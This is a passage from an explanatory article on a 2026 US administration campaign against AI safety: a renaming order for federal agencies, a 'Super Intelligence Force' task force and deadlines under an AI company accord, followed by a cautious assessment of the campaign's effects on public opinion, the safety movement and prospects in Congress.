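He also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers every kind of AI, including systems far less capable than people. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) cites a poll in which 53% of respondents preferred the old term and 9% the new one. It adds that the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise competition concerns, and that private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies'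 alleged coordination to "pace" AI.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) names its four leaders, who report to Trump and Wiles. The four include Michael, who had called the thinking behind AI safety dystopian, and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm behind much of the campaign against AI laws. Their report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027.

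The companies agreed to deadlines for the accord when they met the task force on 3 December. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will also aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January. There is no stated penalty for missing a deadline.

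### Effects on opinion and on the movement

The campaign did not visibly reassure the public. Forlini wrote on 23 September that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, but the Politico poll is a single measurement and cannot show a change by itself. Opinion was already wary in March, when an Ipsos poll that Singer cites found that 66% of American adults wanted AI development to slow down. Coxon's warning, in a post viewed well over 100 million times, appeared only days before the officials' attacks, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

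There is even less evidence about the movement itself. Robinson says it is "on an up" after several difficult years, and points to attendance at the October conference in New York. He has an interest in saying so, and a crowded conference may reflect curiosity more than commitment. Anthropic had begun distancing itself from effective altruism well before September, so its denials are not a result of the campaign. Being called the face of "doomerism" did not stop Amodei's company from completing a record share sale in November.

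The campaign could still matter in Congress. Singer fears that Trump will make AI safety a partisan cause, as he believes happened with climate change. Even after the Democrats' victory in November, an AI law will probably need votes from some Republican senators, and Trump's officials have linked such rules to an un-American ideology.
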